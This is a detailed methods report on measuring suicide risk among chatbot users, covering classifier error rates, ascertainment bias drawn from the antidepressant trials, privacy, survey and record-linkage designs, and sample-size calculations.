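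Developers describe their own systems only in outline. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, uses versions of Claude as classifiers that run alongside the conversation. In December 2025 Anthropic said that its suicide and self-harm classifier flags both possible suicidal ideation and fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm, and that a flag brings up a banner with sources of help. Showing the banner to a novelist does little harm, but a study that relied on the same flags could wrongly count the novelist as a case. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a two-stage system for adults who have named someone to be alerted in a crisis. Software detects a possible danger, and a small team of trained people reviews it before any alert goes out.

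Changes to these systems also change the counts. In September 2025 Slingshot's AI judge, a language model, read 10,000 Ash conversations four times each and flagged 576 of them in at least one reading. In December the rule changed to require a flag in three of the four readings, and the judge flagged 224 of another 10,000 conversations. That is 61% below the September count, but only 13% below the 258 that would have been flagged in September under the December rule.

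Rewording a classifier's instructions can matter just as much. Lyu and colleagues ran their filter on the same 500 borderline prompts and replies before and after revising it. The share it blocked rose from 6% to 16%, mostly because of new wording in the instructions. OpenAI has said it is adjusting its thresholds too. A study should therefore use one version of the classifier for all the logs, old and new.

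Researchers usually judge a classifier against clinicians' opinions, and clinicians disagree. In Lyu and colleagues' study, two trainee clinical psychologists rated 94 messages. They chose the same category for 81 (kappa 0.79) but the same severity for only 59 (kappa 0.51), although their severity ratings were within one level of each other for 89.

Clinicians also agree more readily that a conversation contains a danger than on where the danger starts. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026), five psychologists read 662 simulated conversations for risk of self-harm or harm to others. Their agreement, on a scale similar to kappa, was 0.79 for whole conversations and 0.60 for single turns. When more than one psychologist considered a conversation unsafe, they chose exactly the same turn as the start of the risk 61% of the time. The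 company's own detection system also did better on whole conversations, with a sensitivity of 0.92, compared with 0.57 for single turns. This is another reason to count people or conversations instead of messages.

Two other agreement figures measure how consistently chatbot replies were graded, not how well anyone can tell whether a user is suicidal. OpenAI reported 71% to 77% agreement among clinicians grading ChatGPT's replies. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports agreement of 0.81 between an AI judge and a consensus of clinicians on how safely chatbots had behaved.

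### Why most flags can be wrong

Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. It depends on the classifier's accuracy and also on the base rate, here called prevalence:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The top line is the true cases that the classifier flags. The bottom adds the false alarms.

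If 0.15% of a million user-weeks are true cases, there are 1,500 cases, and a classifier with 90% sensitivity flags 1,350 of them. At 99% specificity, it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 user-weeks, or 9,985. Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags are then correct, a positive predictive value of about 12%. At 99.9% specificity, there are about 999 false alarms and the positive predictive value is about 57%.

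Accuracy figures from test sets hide this problem, because suicidal messages make up a far larger share of test sets than of ordinary use. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports 96.7% sensitivity and 97.8% specificity for suicide, with a positive predictive value of 87.5%. The error counts imply that about one in seven test examples was a true case. At a prevalence of 0.15%, about 6% of the filter's flags would be correct.

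Slingshot ran a more realistic test of the AI judge on 600 random real conversations with Ash. Clinicians who did not know the judge's verdicts found suicidal ideation or non-suicidal self-injury in six. The judge had flagged all six and five others, so its specificity was 99.2% but its positive predictive value was only 54.5%. Such conversations are relatively common on Ash, a mental health app, and at a prevalence of 0.15% the positive predictive value would be about 15%. The judge's sensitivity is also very uncertain because there were only six cases (95% confidence interval 54% to 100%).

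In a footnote to its October 2025 post, OpenAI acknowledges the difficulty and compares its task to testing for a rare disease. But the post gives no sensitivity or specificity for the system behind its estimates. If the 0.15% were just the share of users flagged, a classifier with 99.85% specificity could have produced it with no true cases. That is very unlikely to have happened. Still, without the error rates, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the figure is false alarms.

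### How false alarms hide an effect

False alarms inflate the measured rate and can also make a harmful chatbot look nearly harmless. Suppose one version truly doubles the risk, from 0.15% of users to 0.30%, and researchers use the same classifier, with 90% sensitivity, on a million users in each group.

| | Comparison group | Exposed group | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 1,500 | 3,000 | 2.00 |
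| Flags at 99% specificity | 11,335 | 12,670 | 1.12 |
| Flags at 99.9% specificity | 2,349 | 3,697 | 1.57 |

In the second row, the doubling appears as only a 12% increase, even though the classifier is equally accurate in both groups. This happens because the nearly 10,000 false alarms in each group far outnumber the true cases.

Missed cases distort the ratio much less than false alarms do. With no false alarms, 90% sensitivity in both groups would leave 2,700 cases against 1,350, which is still a doubling. A good safety filter may therefore be poor at measuring relative risk, because its designers will accept many false alarms to avoid missing someone in danger. A researcher estimating relative risk would often do better to accept more missed cases in exchange for fewer false alarms.

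The absolute difference holds up better. At 99% specificity the exposed group has 1,335 extra flags, close to the true excess of 1,500. The general rule is:

apparent difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

But those extra flags are added to thousands of false ones, whose number varies by chance, so a smaller study could easily miss the increase.

All this assumes that the classifier's error rates are the same in both groups. If they differ, the results can show an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose the true rate is 0.15% in both groups, but specificity is 99.0% in one and 99.1% in the other. The first group will have about 10% more flags, almost as large an increase as a true doubling produced in the table. Specificity could easily differ this much if the classifier's input includes the chatbot's replies and one version of the chatbot mentions crisis lines more often.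 Accuracy can also vary between kinds of people. Edgcomb and colleagues found that searching hospital records by diagnostic code and by the complaint recorded on arrival was less sensitive for boys (69%) than for girls (84%).

### Having people check a sample

One remedy is arithmetic. If researchers know the classifier's error rates, they can work back to the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

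With 1.1335% flagged, 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the formula gives the correct rate of 0.15%. If specificity were 98.9% instead, the answer would be 0.04%. Few researchers will know a classifier's specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point.

It is safer to use the classifier only for the search and have people judge the flags, or a random sample of them. Suppose blinded raters read 1,000 random flags from each group in the earlier example. They would find about 119 true cases in the comparison group, or an estimated 1,350 among all 11,335 flags, and about 213 in the exposed group, or an estimated 2,700 among 12,670. The estimated relative risk is again 2.

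To find out what the classifier missed, they must also read chats it did not flag. A simple random sample is inefficient for this. In the comparison group, 150 missed cases are scattered among 988,665 unflagged user-weeks, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. That result would not be very reassuring, because by a statistical rule of thumb, when a sample of *n* contains no cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. Here that is 0.3%, or nearly 3,000 missed cases, which is twice as many cases as the whole group contains.

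Researchers can sample some kinds of chat more heavily and correct for this afterwards, as Edgcomb and colleagues did with 1,713 emergency visits by children. They drew 100 of the 282 visits with both a suicide-related diagnostic code and a suicide-related complaint on arrival, 200 of the 292 with one of these, and 300 of the 1,139 with neither. Blinded clinicians then coded the notes using C-CASA and found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 284 of the 600 visits. The diagnostic codes had missed 82 of those 284.

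Estimating rates for all 1,713 visits requires weighting each sampled visit by the number of visits it represents. A visit with neither sign represents 3.8 visits (1,139 ÷ 300), and one with both represents 2.8. For chat logs, raters could read many of the conversations that scored just below the threshold and fewer of those with very low scores, then weight the results in the same way. They should do this separately in each group being compared, because accuracy may differ between groups.

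### Privacy

All of these checks require people to read what others wrote at some of the worst moments of their lives. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports from leaked documents that people already read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that the prompts can include sensitive personal information. Users may not expect this. Saltz and Leibowicz note that people tell chatbots about intimate matters without clear information about how companies keep, analyse or train on what they share.

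According to a legal analysis published with Keskin's study, HIPAA, the main US federal health privacy law, covers health plans, most healthcare providers and their contractors, so it usually doesn't apply to a chatbot sold directly to the public. Washington State's My Health My Data Act goes further and protects health information that an algorithm has inferred. Under that definition, a "suicide risk" flag is health data even if the user never mentioned an illness. Researchers would have to guard the list of flagged accounts as carefully as the chats.

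Moore and colleagues' study is one example of collecting chat logs with consent. Some participants uploaded their own logs, and others gave theirs to a support organisation, which removed identifying details before the researchers saw anything. This protects people reasonably well, but small details in a long chat history can together identify someone even without a name. A careful study would also let raters read the text only on a secure system and give analysts the raters' codes without the text.

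Asking for consent can bias the measurement. People who agree to share their chats may differ from those who refuse, and people who know a stranger will read their messages may write less about suicide. Reading logs without asking avoids both problems but is much harder to justify, especially for a company studying its own product. In a randomised trial, researchers can ask everyone for permission before assigning them to a group, so any reluctance should affect the groups about equally at the start.

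Researchers also need to decide what to do when a rater finds someone who may be in danger now. A review of year-old logs will usually come too late to help, but an ongoing study may find the person in time. OpenAI aims to review possible Trusted Contact alerts within an hour, and the alerts give only a general reason for concern, without the transcript. A research team that reads recent chats needs a similar plan and trained staff to carry it out, and it should tell participants about the plan before they agree to take part.

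From July 2027, California will require operators of companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship, to report each year on the suicidal ideation they detect. Two companies with equally distressed users could report very different totals if one counts messages and the other counts people, or if one has recently lowered its detection threshold. If companies also published the unit they count, their definition of suicidal ideation and the results of a blinded human check, outsiders could judge whether the totals are comparable without seeing anyone's conversations.

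## Collecting outcomes without the chatbot distorting the count

Two companies with equally distressed users will also report different totals if people find one chatbot easier to confide in. Epidemiologists call this ascertainment bias, meaning that events are detected more often in one group than in the other. Ascertainment bias was the main scientific objection to the FDA's finding about antidepressants in children.

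### More chances to report

Meyer, Salzman and colleagues (2010) report in *Suicidality and Risk of Suicide*, a consensus statement by researchers from universities, government and industry, that staff in most of the antidepressant trials asked only general questions about side effects and had discretion over what they recorded. The trials usually missed a suicidal thought unless the patient mentioned it and staff wrote it down.

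The Institute of Medicine's workshop summary describes two ways antidepressant trials could have inflated the count of suicidal thoughts among patients taking the drugs. A patient with side effects has more contact with staff, and so more chances to mention suicidal thoughts. A patient whose depression is lifting may also talk more freely about suicidal thoughts they already had. Blinding does not prevent either problem, because the drug can change how patients behave even if nobody knows who is taking it.

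Thomas Laughren, who directed the FDA's psychiatry division, told the workshop that ascertainment bias did not fit the pattern of results. Bias from talkative patients or side effects should have raised the count at every age, but the excess risk shrank as patients got older. The excess was also larger in patients with other psychiatric conditions than in those with depression, and larger for suicidal behaviour than for ideation.

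The comparison of behaviour with ideation is the most persuasive of these arguments, because staff are less likely to overlook a suicide attempt than a suicidal thought. But it depends on the adult trials. Meyer and colleagues report no real difference between the results for behaviour and ideation in the children's trials. The argument from age holds only if side effects, and the conversations they prompt, are about as common in 15-year-olds as in 50-year-olds.

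### Two measures that disagreed

In 17 of the 24 children's trials, clinicians also rated every patient on a depression scale with an item on suicidal thoughts, so this measure did not depend on patients volunteering anything. Psychiatric News' *FDA Officials Explain Route To Antidepressant Warnings* (2006) describes how Hammad and colleagues used these scores to look for suicidality that was new or had worsened since the start of treatment.

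The two measures gave different results. In the event reports, patients on the drugs had about twice the risk of patients on placebo (a risk ratio of 1.95). The rating scales showed no sign of harm, with risk ratios of 0.92 for worsening and 0.93 for new suicidality. Hammad and colleagues could not explain the difference and therefore urged caution in interpreting their results.

*Suicidal Thoughts and Behavior With Antidepressant Treatment* (Gibbons, Brown and colleagues, 2012) relied mainly on the rating scales. It analysed repeated scores from 9,185 patients of all ages in trials of fluoxetine and venlafaxine, and added reports of suicide attempts and suicides, but not volunteered reports of ideation. Adults on the drugs had fewer suicidal thoughts and acts than adults on placebo. Among the 708 young people, all from fluoxetine trials, the drug and placebo groups did not differ significantly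 on this measure, although the young people's depression improved.

In a letter to the journal, *Inappropriate Data and Measures Lead to Questionable Conclusions* (2013), Spielmans, Jureidini and colleagues pointed out that the analysis left out young people on venlafaxine, 8 of 182 of whom had suicidal events, compared with none of 179 on placebo. They also argued that the scale items pick up so much mild ideation that they could hide an increase in rarer and more serious events. In a reply printed with the letter, Gibbons's team said that it had no access to the venlafaxine data for young people. It defended the scales on the grounds that trained clinicians had rated patients during the trial, which avoids the biases of spontaneous reports. Gibbons had served as an expert witness for two manufacturers in lawsuits over the drugs, and one of the critics, David Healy, had testified for plaintiffs.

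Mild ideation would dilute a real effect, as a classifier's false alarms would. Suppose 15% of patients in each group score above the threshold for reasons unrelated to the drug, and the drug causes serious events in another 2.5%. Even if the scale catches all of those events, the comparison is 17.5% against 15%, a ratio of only 1.17. The ratio for serious events alone might be 3 or 4.

Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020), in *Duty to Warn*, cite similar figures from the manufacturer's analysis of paroxetine in young people. Blinded reviewers found suicidal events in 3.4% of patients on the drug and 0.9% on placebo, yet the scale items showed no difference. Spielmans and colleagues infer that the items cannot detect suicidal events. The trials do not settle this, because the same pattern would appear if the items were right and patients on paroxetine had more chances to report.

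Recordings of clinicians using the scales provide better evidence against them. In one study of two adult antidepressant trials, which Spielmans and colleagues also cite, 81% of interviews had too few follow-up questions, and in 64% the interviewer failed to clarify ambiguous answers. Asking everyone about suicidal thoughts is therefore not enough if interviewers accept vague answers.

### What systematic questioning found

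One trial changed its method partway through, which gives a rough measure of how much spontaneous reports miss. It enrolled 334 adolescents whose depression had not responded to an earlier antidepressant. Staff relied on spontaneous reports for the first 181 and recorded a suicidal event in 8.8% of them. They asked the last 153 about suicide every week and recorded an event in 20.8%. *Antidepressants in paediatric depression* (Brent, Gibbons and colleagues, 2018) says that spontaneous reports underestimated suicidal events by a factor of 2.5. Weekly questioning also found suicidal behaviour sooner, after two weeks instead of five, according to a summary in the medical journal NEJM.

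Participants were not randomly assigned to the two methods, so the later recruits may have been somewhat more suicidal. But the rate of serious adverse events hardly changed, at 7.3% under the old method and 8.4% under the new one. This suggests that the two groups were about equally ill, and that questioning mostly uncovered events that had not led to a hospital stay or another emergency.

Staff missed more than half the events, but this would not have created a false difference between drug and placebo if they had missed the same share in both groups. With so many events missed, however, the share could have differed widely between the groups. If patients on a drug had reported 60% of their suicidal events and patients on placebo 40%, the drug would have appeared to raise the risk by half even if it had no effect on it.

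Brent and colleagues also cite one of the few placebo-controlled trials to use systematic questioning, in which suicidal events were no more frequent on duloxetine or fluoxetine than on placebo. This is only mildly reassuring, because the trial had 117 young people on each drug and 103 on placebo, and a few events either way could have hidden a doubling of the risk. Neither drug relieved depression significantly better than placebo, so the trial also provides little evidence about patients in whom the drugs have a strong effect.

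In *Duty to Warn?*, a joint interview (Ignaszewski and Spielmans, 2020), the psychiatrist Martha Ignaszewski explains that a review she co-wrote of newer trials with systematic questioning also found no increased risk. Some of the data behind that review later turned out to be wrong, because researchers had counted events as happening on placebo when patients had already stopped taking it.

### The Columbia scale

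These newer trials used a questionnaire called the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS). Kelly Posner's team at Columbia developed it as the forward-looking counterpart of C-CASA, the scheme for classifying old records. An interviewer asks every participant the same questions before treatment and at each visit. The interview has six screening questions, two on ideation and four on behaviour, and up to 19 questions in total, depending on the answers. It takes 2 to 15 minutes.

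C-CASA has a single category for ideation, but the C-SSRS has five levels, from a wish to be dead, through general thoughts of suicide, to active thoughts with a plan and an intention to act. The form gives the interviewer definitions and follow-up questions, and the interviewer classifies each event during the interview.

By 2010 the FDA's psychiatry division required this kind of assessment, at the start and during treatment, in trials of all drugs that act on the central nervous system. The agency issued draft guidance on the policy that year and a revised draft in 2012. Companies could in principle use another scale, but the FDA had decided that only the C-SSRS covered every C-CASA category. It wanted evidence from a direct comparison that any other scale agreed with the C-SSRS.

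Some of the experts behind the consensus statement thought this was premature. Meyer and colleagues note that the scale existed in 90 languages but that nobody had published evidence that it worked equally well in them. There was also little evidence that its scores changed when a patient's risk changed, which is what a trial needs to detect. Two specialists in psychological measurement argued that no questionnaire can establish whether someone intended to die, and that a mental health professional has to decide. (Posner was among the statement's authors, as was the developer of a competing scale.)

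The FDA's test for alternative questionnaires is also flawed, because it treats the C-SSRS as the gold standard. If a better questionnaire disagreed with the C-SSRS because the C-SSRS was wrong, the test would count that disagreement against the better questionnaire.

A chatbot study with thousands of participants would need the self-administered version, because clinicians could not interview everyone every few weeks. The most important gap is the evidence for that version. In 2010 it consisted of a small pilot study in which an automated version distinguished patients admitted to hospital for suicidal behaviour from hospital staff. That is an easy test, whereas a trial would need to distinguish someone who has begun to wish to be dead from someone who is only having a bad week.

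### Whether asking does harm

Repeated questions about suicide would be a poor remedy if they prompted suicidal thoughts. Gould and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs* (2005), a randomised trial with more than 2,300 students at six high schools in New York State. Some students completed a survey with questions about suicide, and the others completed one without them. Two days later, everyone answered the suicide questions. Students who had already seen the questions were no more distressed than the others, and 4.7% of them reported suicidal ideation since the first survey, compared with 3.9% of the others, a difference chance could easily explain. Among students with symptoms of depression or a past suicide attempt, those who had been asked in the first survey did no worse than those who had not.

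This is good evidence that asking once is safe. Researchers in a chatbot trial might ask every week for months, which is a heavier burden. If they ask both groups equally often, any harm from the questions should not favour one chatbot over the other, but it could still affect participants. The questions might also lead some people to seek help they would not otherwise have sought, making a harmful chatbot look less harmful than it would be in ordinary use.

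### When the product draws out the outcome

A chatbot may be both the suspected cause of suicidal thoughts and the only place where a person mentions them. Unlike a tablet in a drug trial, it can ask about those thoughts, and its tone, memory and follow-up questions all affect how many people disclose them.

Suppose 2% of users have suicidal ideation under either of two versions of a chatbot. With one version, 30% of them tell the chatbot, so 0.6% of all users have ideation that appears in the logs. The other version is warmer, and 45% tell it, so the figure is 0.9%. The relative risk calculated from the logs is 1.5, although neither version has affected anyone's thoughts.

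The general rule is:

relative risk in the logs = true relative risk × (disclosure to the new version ÷ disclosure to the old version)

With other invented figures, the logs can even reverse the answer:

| Version | Users with ideation | Share who disclose it | Rate in the logs | Relative risk in the logs | True relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 30% | 0.60% | 1 | 1 |
| Warmer, no effect | 2% | 45% | 0.90% | 1.5 | 1 |
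| Warmer, helpful | 1.5% | 45% | 0.68% | 1.13 | 0.75 |
| Colder, no effect | 2% | 15% | 0.30% | 0.5 | 1 |
| Colder, harmful | 3% | 15% | 0.45% | 0.75 | 1.5 |

The warmer version in the third row prevents a quarter of cases but still looks slightly dangerous in the logs. The colder version in the last row looks safer than the original, although it raises the true risk by half. A company that judged its models by their logs could therefore unknowingly choose the worst one, or improve its figures by making a chatbot that people are less willing to confide in.

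In the trial that changed its method, weekly questions more than doubled the rate of recorded events. If an update made a chatbot ask users directly whether they were thinking of suicide, explicit statements could rise sharply too. They might also appear earlier in people's use of the product, which could look like a harmful effect that starts quickly. Even a perfect classifier would not correct this distortion, because it can only find what people have typed.

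Researchers could correct the logs if they knew the disclosure rates. They could estimate these rates by surveying users of each version, finding those with suicidal ideation and, with their consent, checking how many had mentioned it to the chatbot. But the estimates would apply only to the versions studied, and a team that already has a good survey can use it to compare the versions directly.

### Surveys outside the chat

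The simplest alternative is to ask everyone the same questions on the same days, outside the product. The research team would send the questions by email, text message or a separate app, once before assigning anyone to a group and then at fixed intervals. The chatbot should have no access to the questions or answers, and anyone who follows up on an answer should not know which version the participant uses. A survey can also include people who don't use any chatbot.

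Giving both groups the same survey does not make them equally willing to report suicidal thoughts. Someone who has spent a month discussing suicide with a warm chatbot may find it easier to tick "yes" on a form. This is the old objection about talkative patients, and using the C-SSRS does not fully resolve it either.

Dropout can bring back the bias that the survey was meant to remove. Suppose each group has 10,000 people, of whom 200 have suicidal ideation. Among everyone else, 80% answer the survey in both groups. Among those with ideation, 70% answer in the first group and 50% in the second, perhaps because the second chatbot has left them more withdrawn. The survey then finds 140 cases among 7,980 replies in the first group and 100 among 7,940 in the second, a relative risk of 1.39 when the true value is 1. Researchers should make equal efforts to reach non-responders in both groups,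 publish the response rates and show how the result would change if the missing people had fared worse than those who replied.

A survey intrudes less on privacy than reading chats, because it collects a few answers instead of months of conversation. But the answers cannot be anonymous if someone is to help a participant in danger. The C-SSRS includes set criteria for referring a person to a mental health professional.

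### Linked health records

With consent, researchers can match participants to hospital and death records. Few participants drop out, because they don't have to answer any questions, and death records capture suicides, which a survey cannot. Records are strongest for suicidal behaviour, which arguably should take priority over ideation. Laughren considered ideation a poor substitute for more serious outcomes and told the Institute of Medicine's workshop that the FDA's later pooled analyses would probably not use ideation.

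Most suicidal thoughts never lead to a hospital visit, and hospital codes miss many that do. A helpful chatbot might also persuade people in crisis to go to an emergency department, which would make it appear to have caused those crises. Researchers can partly check for this by looking separately at deaths and at injuries so serious that the person would probably have reached hospital without the chatbot's encouragement.

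Matching intrudes on privacy more than a survey does. Many people use a chatbot with only an email address, but matching requires their legal name and date of birth. It also creates a file that connects a person's chatbot account to their medical history. One safeguard is to have a separate organisation do the matching and send the researchers only coded outcomes, so that the chatbot company has no access to medical records and the hospital can't see any chats.

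A study should choose one main source of outcomes in advance and report the others separately. Meyer and colleagues say that counting a person as a case if the survey, the records or the logs show suicidality is useful for protecting patients, but can inflate estimates of risk in a trial because the false alarms from every source add up. Including the logs also reintroduces the difference in disclosure.

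### People who stop using the chatbot

Someone who stops using the chatbot may have recovered, switched to a competitor or become too ill to continue. If people who are getting worse tend to abandon one version, that version will look safer than it is in any count limited to current users. Researchers therefore need to keep surveying everyone they assigned to a version, including those who quit on the first day.

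Researchers also need to record what each participant uses after leaving the trial. For example, Spielmans and colleagues recount that in the federally funded fluoxetine trial, 10 of the 109 adolescents on fluoxetine alone had a suicidal event in the first 12 weeks, compared with 3 of the 112 on placebo. A later paper on the full 36 weeks reported 16 in the fluoxetine group and 12 in the placebo group, and the difference was no longer significant. But only 3 of those 12 placebo-group patients were taking placebo when the event happened. Four had left the trial and started medication elsewhere, and five had their event on medication after the placebo phase ended.

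A smaller version of the problem affected one of the newer trials in Ignaszewski's review. Its published count was 11 events among 155 young people on escitalopram and 9 among 157 on placebo, but 2 of the 9 happened after the patients had switched from placebo to escitalopram. Ignaszewski accepted the correction in the joint interview.

Researchers should normally count people in the group they were randomly assigned to, because this keeps the groups comparable. This becomes misleading when much of the comparison group has started using the treatment. In a chatbot trial this could happen within days, since someone who has to give up one chatbot can open another for free. The main analysis should still follow the original assignment, but a second should group people by what they were using when the event occurred.

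Former users are the hardest participants to keep, and researchers may need a phone number or a relative's name to reach them. Contacting a relative could reveal that the person joined a study about suicide, so researchers should agree with each participant at the start on whom they may call and what they may say.

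## How many users a study needs

Suicidal events are so rare that researchers can keep in touch with every participant and still learn very little. *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs) and suicide in adults* (Gunnell, Saperia and Ashby, 2005) pooled trials of more than 40,000 people that drug companies had sent to the British regulator. There were 16 suicides, a count critics later contrasted with the FDA's eight. The odds ratio for suicide was 0.85, with a 95% interval of 0.20 to 3.40, so the results were consistent with the drugs reducing the odds of suicide by 80% or more than tripling them. Four of the 16 people had died after stopping treatment, and excluding them raised the odds ratio to 1.24, which changed the estimate from a lower risk on the drugs to a higher one.

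### The formula

Before starting a trial, researchers choose the smallest effect they want to be able to detect and work out how many people that requires. For a yes-or-no outcome in two groups of equal size, a standard formula is:

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] ÷ (p1 − p2)²

The two risks, p1 and p2, are proportions, so 2% becomes 0.02. The terms in square brackets measure how much the results would vary by chance. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5%, which means that if the chatbot has no effect, the researchers still have a 5% chance of finding an increase or a decrease in risk. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means they have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they assumed.

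To detect a rise from 2% to 4%, for example, they need:

2.8² × [0.0196 + 0.0384] ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,140 people per group

*Statistical primer*, a guide to these calculations, has a slightly longer formula that gives 1,141.

| Risk in comparison group | Risk in exposed group | People per group | Expected events in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 1,140 | 23 and 46 |
| 0.15% | 0.18% | 287,000 | 430 and 517 |
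| 0.15% | 0.165% | 1.1 million | 1,650 and 1,815 |
| 14 deaths per 100,000 a year | 21 deaths per 100,000 a year | 560,000, followed for a year | 78 and 118 |

The 0.15% is OpenAI's weekly estimate for ChatGPT. The 14 deaths are close to the worldwide average of about 13 per 100,000 a year reported in *Antidepressants and Suicide Risk* (Pompili, Serafini and colleagues, 2010).

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample needed, because the formula divides by the difference squared. For a given relative risk, researchers need about the same number of events whether the outcome is common or rare. Detecting a doubling takes about 23 events in the comparison group, which requires about 1,140 people in that group if their risk is 2% and about 15,600 if it is 0.15%.

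Gunnell and colleagues estimated that an antidepressant trial would need about 1.9 million people in total to detect a 20% fall in suicide, and 262,000 to detect a halving. Non-fatal self-harm was about eight times as common in the trials, so detecting the same reductions in it would require 220,000 and 31,000 people, respectively.

The usual settings allow a 5% chance of a false alarm but a 20% chance of missing a real effect. Gan (2025) explains in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* that this reflects greater concern about false positives than false negatives. That priority is questionable in a safety study, where a missed effect means people continue to be harmed. Raising the power from 80% to 90% replaces 0.84 with 1.28 in the sample-size formula and requires about a third more people.

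### When nobody has an event

Small studies often record no suicidal events, which can be weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, if none of n people has an event, any true risk below about 3/n is still reasonably compatible with that result. If the true risk is p, the chance of seeing no events is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The rule works for groups of more than about 30 people. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting no complications from keyhole operations.

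Each group in the federally funded fluoxetine trial had about 110 adolescents. If no one in a group of 100 has an event, the true risk could still be as high as 3%. A chatbot that made one user in 50 suicidal would produce no events among 100 users 13% of the time. Researchers would need 2,000 people without an event to lower that 3% upper limit to 0.15%, and more than 21,000 to lower it to 14 per 100,000.

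### When people ignore their assignment

In a chatbot trial, some people asked to use the product will never open it, and some asked to avoid it will use it anyway. Suppose 80% of the first group and 20% of the second use it. If using it raises the risk from 2% to 4%, the first group's risk is 3.6% (0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 2%) and the second group's is 2.4%. The groups differ by 1.2 points instead of 2, which is 60% of the real effect, because their rates of use differ by only 60 percentage points. The sample must therefore grow by about 1/0.6², or 2.8 times, from 1,140 to about 3,160 per group.

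The required sample grows quickly as the difference in chatbot use between the groups shrinks. If use differs by only 30 percentage points, the sample must be 11 times as large as it would be with a 100-point difference, and at 10 points it must be 100 times as large. A trial that only encourages people to use a free chatbot less could easily produce a difference this small.

Researchers can divide the observed difference by 0.6 to estimate the effect on people whose use the assignment changed. This does not recover any power, because the width of the confidence interval is also divided by 0.6. A developer comparing two versions has less trouble with people not following their assignment, because it controls which version each account receives. However, the effects of two versions of one chatbot will probably differ less than the effects of a chatbot and no chatbot.

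### Ways to need fewer people

Researchers can recruit people who are more likely to have an event. *A Novel Brief Therapy for Patients Who Attempt Suicide* describes a trial in people who had recently attempted suicide. The researchers expected 30% of the comparison group to make another attempt, against 15% of the treated group. By the formula above, 118 people per group would be enough to detect this. (The trial's own calculation used the time to the next attempt and came to only 116 people in total, which looks optimistic.)

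The result of such a trial applies mainly to people like the participants. A chatbot might help someone who already has a therapist and harm a lonely teenager with no psychiatric history. Drug trials usually leave out acutely suicidal people. Including them in a chatbot trial would require close supervision, which might prevent some of the events the trial was meant to count.

Another option is to study a group in which suicidal thoughts are common. *Evaluation of the SPIRIT Integrated Suicide Prevention Programme*, the plan for a trial in rural Gujarat, assumed that 19% of adolescents in India have suicidal ideation. Detecting a fall to 15% would take 2,866 students. But the researchers were assigning whole villages, and they increased the sample to 4,557 because students in the same school tend to resemble each other, so each additional student adds less information. Anyone who assigned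 chatbots by school or household would need a similar adjustment.

Longer follow-up records more events, so if the death rates in the table stayed constant, following people for two years instead of one would halve the number required. But when the harm comes early, longer follow-up makes it harder to detect. Suppose 1% of people have an event in any eight-week period without a chatbot, and starting to use one causes events in another 0.5%, all in the first eight weeks. At eight weeks the comparison is 1.5% against 1%, and the study needs about 7,700 people per group. After a year it is 7% against 6.5%, and the study needs about 39,500 per group, because the excess is the same size but there are many more unrelated events. In a longer trial, the developer also has more time to change the model, and participants have more time to ignore their assignment.

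A continuous score contains more information than a yes or a no, so a study that uses one needs fewer people. The trial in *Telehealth Brief Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Suicide Prevention* scored the intensity of suicidal thoughts at the start and four times over the following year. The researchers wanted to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary). With one measurement per person, this would take about 174 people per group (2 × 2.8² ÷ 0.3²). Repeated measurements reduce the number further, because they average out good and bad days. Averaging four scores per person cuts the required sample by 30% if any two of a person's scores have a correlation of 0.6, and by 60% if the correlation is only 0.2.

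An average score can hide severe harm to a few people. Suppose a chatbot worsens the scores of 1% of its users by two standard deviations and has no effect on the rest. The average worsens by only 0.02 standard deviations, and a study needs about 39,200 people per group to detect that. If the same harm doubles the share of people with severe suicidal thoughts from 1% to 2%, a study that counts those people needs only about 2,300 per group. If the chatbot also makes everyone else feel slightly better, the average score can improve despite the harm.

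Researchers can reduce this problem by analysing vulnerable groups separately. *Effects of selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors on rating-scale-assessed suicidality in adults* analysed scores on the suicide item of a depression scale separately for 18- to 24-year-olds and older adults.

### Combining thoughts with acts

The FDA gained power by counting suicidal thoughts and suicidal acts as one outcome. Across all the adult trials, as Stone and colleagues report, the choice of outcome changed both the estimate and its precision:

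| Outcome | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal ideation or behaviour | 0.85 | 0.71 to 1.02 |
| Suicidal behaviour | 1.12 | 0.79 to 1.58 |
| Death by suicide | 2.13 | 0.41 to 10.99 |

The combined outcome gives by far the narrowest interval, but the estimate moves from slight protection towards harm as the outcome becomes more serious. The intervals overlap, so chance could explain the whole pattern. Still, Gunnell and colleagues found a similar pattern in the British data, with odds ratios of 0.77 for suicidal thoughts and 1.57 for non-fatal self-harm. They suggested that chance, uneven reporting or two opposing effects of the drugs might explain the difference. Stone and colleagues later proposed opposing effects too.

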